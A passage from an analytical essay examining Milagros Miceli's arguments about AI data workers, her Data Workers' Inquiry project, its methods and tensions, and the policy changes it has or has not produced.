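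The events of 2026 make her charge harder to sustain, at least in its general form. Axios (December 2026) reports in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development in September, and that Altman and Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

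These proposals would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors, which is unexpected given Miceli's remark. But there are reasons to share some of her suspicion. A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already there. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Endorsing a plan is also easier than accepting a law, and Congress has not yet enacted one. None of the measures above concerns data workers, so Miceli could accept that Amodei is sincere and still object that the debate leaves them out.

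Miceli's remark may explain why some executives talk about extinction, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong, because motive is a poor guide to whether the danger exists. People without a stake in the companies also worry about extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned of the risk for years, and in October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to the laboratories' staff.

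*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) describes survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the claim that the public can attend to only one kind of danger. It leaves open whether talk of extinction risk takes up legislators' time, research money or newspaper space, which matter more for data workers than how survey respondents feel after reading a headline.

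Miceli also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. In a 2023 essay for the Social Science Research Council, she and Williams wrote that any present or future harm from AI results directly from "deliberate human decisions" by companies seeking profit and power. This is a useful reply to people who speak of AI as if it developed on its own. But it doesn't rule out extinction, because building a dangerous system would be a human decision too. It also leaves little room for accidents, and many people who worry about extinction fear that a system will do something its makers never chose.

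Williams and colleagues argue that if governments stopped companies from exploiting labour, those companies could not spread harmful technology as quickly. People who fear extinction from AI might also welcome this delay. Its length would depend on data work's share of the cost of AI, which the essay does not give.

### Does her case depend on AI being weak?

In a public lecture in Buenos Aires in late 2025, Miceli described three forms of exploitation behind the growth of AI, according to Asia Business Daily. She said companies exploit creativity by training models on people's work without asking. They exploit labour by hiding and underpaying data workers, which she called a deliberate way "to avoid costs and responsibility". They also exploit resources, because data centres use large amounts of water and electricity and burden the people who live nearby. She said that after the construction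 boom, a data centre creates only 150 to 200 jobs, about as many as a large supermarket, which might pollute less and be worth more.

She also said that AI does not create, but only extracts and mixes human work on a massive scale, "producing low-quality results". This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics done with AI the following year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). It was written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In October OpenAI had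 posted hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by a model that mostly worked from a single prompt per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

Claude learned from human mathematics and Alpöge guided its early approach, but human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas. If a proof that had eluded them for more than 160 years counts as mixing existing ideas, then mixing can produce something new and excellent. Miceli was speaking mainly about creative work, where no computer can check whether a result is good, and the quotation is a translation. Her judgement may still hold for many generated pictures and articles, but it doesn't hold for AI in general.

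Her objection about consent still holds, because whether companies should have asked artists and writers before using their work doesn't depend on how good the output is. If the output is good, the people who made the originals have more to lose from the competition. The point about data centres holds only in part. The number of local jobs is the same whatever the models can do, but a comparison with a supermarket also has to include what people elsewhere gain from the computing, and that gain grows as the models improve.

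Her argument about power becomes stronger as AI becomes more capable. She told the audience in Buenos Aires that a few corporations controlling data, infrastructure and labour would in effect decide what counts as true. The title of her 2023 interview with Garabano quotes her saying that we should stop treating these problems as computational or ethical and see them as problems of concentrated power. A company whose AI can prove famous theorems has more of this power than one that sells a poor chatbot that relies on hidden workers. Miceli and those who fear extinction have more in common here than her remark about crocodile tears suggests, because both want to know who can stop such a company.

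Miceli gives two reasons for improving data workers' conditions, and automation would affect them differently. One is that better conditions produce better data, which matters only while developers need what these workers produce, so this reason would lose its force if models learned to do the checking. The other is decency, which would still apply and also covers people whom the work has already harmed and whose jobs may disappear.

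## Who should speak for data workers, and what does she want changed?

Reporters often call Miceli when they want an answer to AI hype. In April 2024 she told the Weizenbaum Institute that she would rather discuss her research for its own sake, but takes every chance to talk to the press because she wants data work in the news. She also wonders why she is the one in front of the camera. NDAs keep many data workers from speaking. When workers do speak, she said, their stories are good for ratings, but if an employer then retaliates, "nobody reacts or intervenes".

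Miceli had doubts about her own research as well as the press, because her research had not improved data workers' conditions. "I built a career on those data workers' stories," she wrote in May 2025 in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*. TIME's account of her unease, published that August, probably came from her, so it adds little independent evidence of why she changed course.

### How the Data Workers' Inquiry works

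Miceli took the idea for the Data Workers' Inquiry from Karl Marx, who published a questionnaire of 100 questions for French workers in 1880. Marx wanted "exact and positive knowledge" of their conditions. The Inquiry's *Our Methodology* quotes his argument that only the workers could fully describe what they suffered, and that only they could put it right. He also hoped that answering the questions would encourage them to organise.

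In Miceli's version, each community researcher decides what to ask, how to investigate it and how to present the results, whereas Marx wrote the questions himself. Miceli began planning the project in mid-2023 with Adio Dinika, who had studied platform work in sub-Saharan Africa. Camilla Salim Wagner and Laurenz Sachenbacher joined to run it day to day, followed by Krystal Kauffman, a data worker and organiser. Miceli recalls that potential funders nodded politely until they realised this was not another "responsible AI" project. Gebru was the first to agree to help.

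*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 data workers from ten countries produced 21 works between 2023 and 2025, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports. The project paid them €35 an hour, about what a new researcher earns at a German university, for 50 to 70 hours of work, or €1,750 to €2,450 each. Community researchers also managed a separate budget for travel and for paying interviewees, illustrators and translators.

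Each worker received training in research methods and an adviser from the organising team, if possible one who spoke their language. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication. The workers keep authorship of their pieces and can publish under their own names or anonymously. Anyone may reuse the pieces with credit, partly so that journalists can quote them instead of asking the workers to relive their experiences in another interview.

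Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content for Meta at Sama in Nairobi, joined the project with three co-workers. They had different interests and some conflicts, so they decided to work separately. For her inquiry, Ranta chose to study migrant women at Sama, whose dependence on work visas made them more vulnerable to abuse. She interviewed female colleagues and turned their accounts into a zine, a small self-published magazine, called *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*.

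She had never done anything like it, and at times the responsibility overwhelmed her. The organising team helped her structure the story and, with her agreement, hired a copyeditor. She turned down the first sample illustrations and chose a designer from Brazil and an illustrator from Germany. Returning to accounts of sexual violence retraumatised her, so Miceli brought in a trauma therapist for all the community researchers. Miceli later wrote that she should have done this earlier.

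Ranta also learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stuck in Nairobi with debts, unpaid rent and expiring visas. She began to organise help, and the team raised money with the Berlin organisation Superrr. Eleven women were able to buy new passports and tickets home.

### Sharing the stage

The project changed who appeared with Miceli in public. International Network on Digital Labor's *The Data Workers' Inquiry* (2024) lists Miceli, three colleagues from the organising team, and the data workers Alexis Chavez and Oskarina Fuentes as speakers in a keynote session at a conference on digital labour in Santiago, Chile, in October 2024. The researchers were to discuss the method and its limits, and the workers were to cover tasks, conditions and organising in Latin America.

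Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, made an animated film for the Inquiry. She was the only member of her Facebook and WhatsApp groups to join the Inquiry formally, but she consulted the others throughout, and together they decided not to name the platforms they worked for. They also wrote a joint statement of grievances, which she used when she testified at the European Parliament. This made her more of a representative than someone who describes only their own experience.

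Miceli joined Kauffman, Mathenge and Okinyi on the Sundance panel about *Ghost in the Machine*, and was the only one of them who had not done data work or moderation. According to the Sundance Institute, the discussion was partly about how film-makers find and shape a story with the people who appear in it. This is also a difficulty for the Inquiry.

Miceli still gives talks without data workers, especially to other academics. On 23 October 2025 she spoke online for the sociology department at LMU, a university in Munich. The abstract, LMU's *A Data Workers' Inquiry* (2025), lists the theory behind the method, its practical steps and its "key challenges and tensions" as topics. Awards also still go to her. TIME (2025) described the Inquiry as a project that "puts power in the hands of AI data labelers", but put Miceli on its list.

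Miceli's re:publica session with Sabine Pfeiffer in May 2026 was about class. *Click Meets Class* (Pfeiffer and Miceli, 2026) proposed to discuss what solidarity could mean when employers prize some skilled work and keep other digital labour precarious and hidden. Pfeiffer chairs the board of bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digitalisation. According to bidt's account of the session (2026), software increasingly measures and evaluates a very broad group of people, including data labellers, copywriters, Uber drivers and staff at large technology companies. The account directly quotes only Pfeiffer, so it is unclear which of the points were Miceli's.

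The Inquiry's experience suggests this solidarity will be hard to build. Some content moderators in Kenya told the team they were tech workers, while moderators in Germany insisted they were data workers. One group of platform labellers did not want to be classed with moderators, who they thought had better legal protection. If data workers disagree about whether they belong together, it will be even harder to persuade a copywriter in Munich that she belongs with them.

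### Is it safe for workers to speak, and are they typical?

Data workers can lose their jobs for speaking in public. Miceli told Dachwitz that a content moderator at Telus International, an outsourcing company, suffered retaliation in 2023 after testifying to the Bundestag, the German parliament, about conditions in Essen. Migrants risk more, because they can lose their visas along with their jobs.

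She replied that the Inquiry offers anonymity and legal advice, and that the workers' willingness to take the risk shows how serious the problems are. She added that they rely on public pressure for protection. This last point is weak, because three months earlier she had said that nobody intervenes when workers get into trouble.

Three moderators at Telus in Germany made a podcast for the Inquiry, using Marx's questionnaire adapted to their own jobs. Despite strict NDAs, they named both Telus and its client, Meta. They used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted, and recorded in German because their accents in English might have given them away, though a manager who knows the staff well might still guess who they are. They belonged to the trade union ver.di, but on the podcast they discussed its failure to give them legal protection.

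Safety also affects who takes part. The Inquiry accepts only data workers already involved in organising, for example through a union or a works council (an elected body that represents a company's employees). Miceli and her colleagues explain that these people have the knowledge and contacts to handle the risks. This is a good reason to choose them, but their involvement in organising makes them unusual among data workers.

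*Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2024 report that Miceli co-wrote for The Left, includes a survey of 577 people in nine European countries who do very small online tasks. Fewer than 20% of them depended on platforms as their main source of income, and three quarters earned less than €50 a month from the tasks. NDAs were uncommon among those recruited through online platforms but universal in outsourcing companies, so Miceli's statement to Dachwitz that most data workers are subject to NDAs does not seem to hold for European platform workers. A third of the respondents were from Portugal, so the sample is not representative, but it includes many people for whom data work is a small sideline. Such people are unlikely to join a works council or spend 50 hours on an inquiry.

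Miceli argues for using insiders as researchers because they get better information. She has interviewed about 100 data workers herself, but she told Dachwitz that she will never know how it feels to depend on this work. Community researchers know what to ask, and their colleagues trust them immediately. This helps when they ask about sexual abuse or drug use at work, which people may hide from a visiting academic, but it does not help establish how common the abuse is.

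Not all the participants share the project's politics. One community researcher supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism. Miceli and colleagues report this and ask whether they had assumed that workers would agree with them. They haven't settled whether a Marxist method should make room for such views.

### Who controls the result?

The organising team still chooses the participants, advises them, suggests edits and publishes their work. Miceli wrote that every edit she suggested "felt like a small betrayal", because it might make a piece easier to read but less like its author. She and her colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this tension, and say researchers should acknowledge it openly. Other academics have raised the opposite objection, asking what the team contributed if the workers did the research.

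Pay is part of the problem too. Miceli found in her own studies that workers are less likely to challenge a client when they badly need the money. For someone who usually earns $2 an hour, €35 is an exceptional wage, and a community researcher who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to reject an edit. Participants can clearly make their own decisions, since Ranta turned down illustrations and the podcasters named companies. But the team chose to write about these cases, and none of the 25 community researchers is credited as an author on that paper, though they are thanked in its acknowledgements.

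Researchers can reduce their control by working with an organisation that workers already run. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) comes from a project developed with the African Content Moderators Union to help workers collect information for the union's campaigns. A union can press its own priorities more easily than an individual can, but it also has its own leaders and interests, and workers who don't belong to it are still not heard.

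### What she asks for

Most of Miceli's demands on companies come from the community researchers. She told Dachwitz that they want higher wages, more stable contracts, and psychological support for dangerous work such as moderation. Many are proud of contributing to a safer internet and want recognition for it. Some also argue they could do their jobs better if companies used technology to help them communicate, not just to monitor them.

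She wants lawmakers to protect employees of outsourcing companies as well as platform workers. In the report for The Left, she and her co-authors complain that policy on platform work has concentrated on jobs tied to a place, such as driving and delivery. They argue that people who do small tasks online are platform workers too, and that legislators neglect them partly because of a widespread belief that they do the work by choice.

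Her most specific proposal is for universities. Academics also buy data work, and she thinks they need rules for treating these workers, as they have for interviewees. In April 2024 her team was writing guidelines that it hoped to submit to the German Research Foundation and the Association for Computing Machinery, and was discussing something similar with the Weizenbaum Institute's ethics board. Such rules could work faster than a new law, because a university can refuse to approve a study that underpays people. But MTurk workers had already written guidelines for academic clients in 2014, so the harder task is probably getting institutions to enforce such guidelines. As of December 2026, neither the foundation nor the association appears to have adopted her team's version.

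Miceli thinks workers need unions to stand up to technology companies, but she criticises the existing ones. Many community researchers belong to unions, but they are spread across different organisations, which weakens them. Many are also dissatisfied with the large traditional unions and want to form their own. Her team is now working with the moderators in Germany on the lack of support they described in their podcast.

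Miceli wants the public to understand that data workers help make systems that will judge everyone and decide who gets access to resources. She also called on people to boycott companies that support unjust or harmful AI. Such a boycott is difficult in practice because NDAs hide which companies buy which work. It could also put data workers out of work before it raised anyone's pay, a risk she did not discuss in the interview.

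### What has changed?

The clearest result of the Inquiry is the help for the eleven women in Nairobi, which came directly out of Ranta's research. The Data Labelers Association in Kenya is a more lasting result, though its founders deserve most of the credit. Miceli writes that a group of Kenyan data workers decided to create it and then asked her team for support. Data Workers' Inquiry (2025) dates the launch to 13 February 2025 and mentions continuing help with coordination and media strategy. Michael Geoffrey Asia, one of the community researchers, is now the association's secretary general.

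By October 2025 the association had 800 members and was planning a code of conduct for the large labelling platforms, according to AFP (2025). It also wants better pay and mental health care and an end to harsh NDAs. 404 Media describes a large event the association held in Nairobi to recruit members. A code of conduct could put pressure on companies, but it binds only those that agree to it, and AFP noted that Kenya had no law regulating annotation.

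Miceli also says that her team supported the moderators in Germany when they founded a works council at Telus. In the later paper, she and her colleagues write that these workers already had one when they joined the Inquiry. The team may have helped the council but probably did not create it.

On 22 February 2024 a panel of data workers spoke at a forum in the European Parliament that called for the adoption of the Platform Work Directive. Télécom Paris' *(Un)Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the organisers' announcement of a later event, calls the forum a "turning point" in the directive's adoption.

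The timing makes this unlikely. The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 February 2024, two weeks before the panel. Opposition from a few governments then held it up. It went through in March because Estonia and Greece changed their position, and there is no evidence that the data workers persuaded them. The panel may still have made some members of the Parliament more aware of online data work.

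The directive gives Miceli part of what she wants. It helps platform workers claim the rights of employees and requires platforms to let them communicate privately with each other. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. But it covers only work done in the European Union, so it doesn't help Fuentes in Colombia or labellers in Kenya. The moderators at Telus were already employees, and their complaints were about how the company treated them.

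On 21 November 2024, after the directive's final adoption, Miceli, Casilli and Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the European Parliament, held a workshop at the Parliament with data workers and organisers from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States. Miceli also read out a letter from the anonymous moderators in Germany at a parliamentary hearing. She was again the speaker, but she presented the workers' own demands, and they could remain anonymous.

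re:publica's page on Miceli credits her work with informing policy in Europe and Latin America, without naming a law. She and her colleagues have not identified a law or a company contract that changed because of the Inquiry. Miceli made no such claim in her May 2025 essay, where she wrote that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry".
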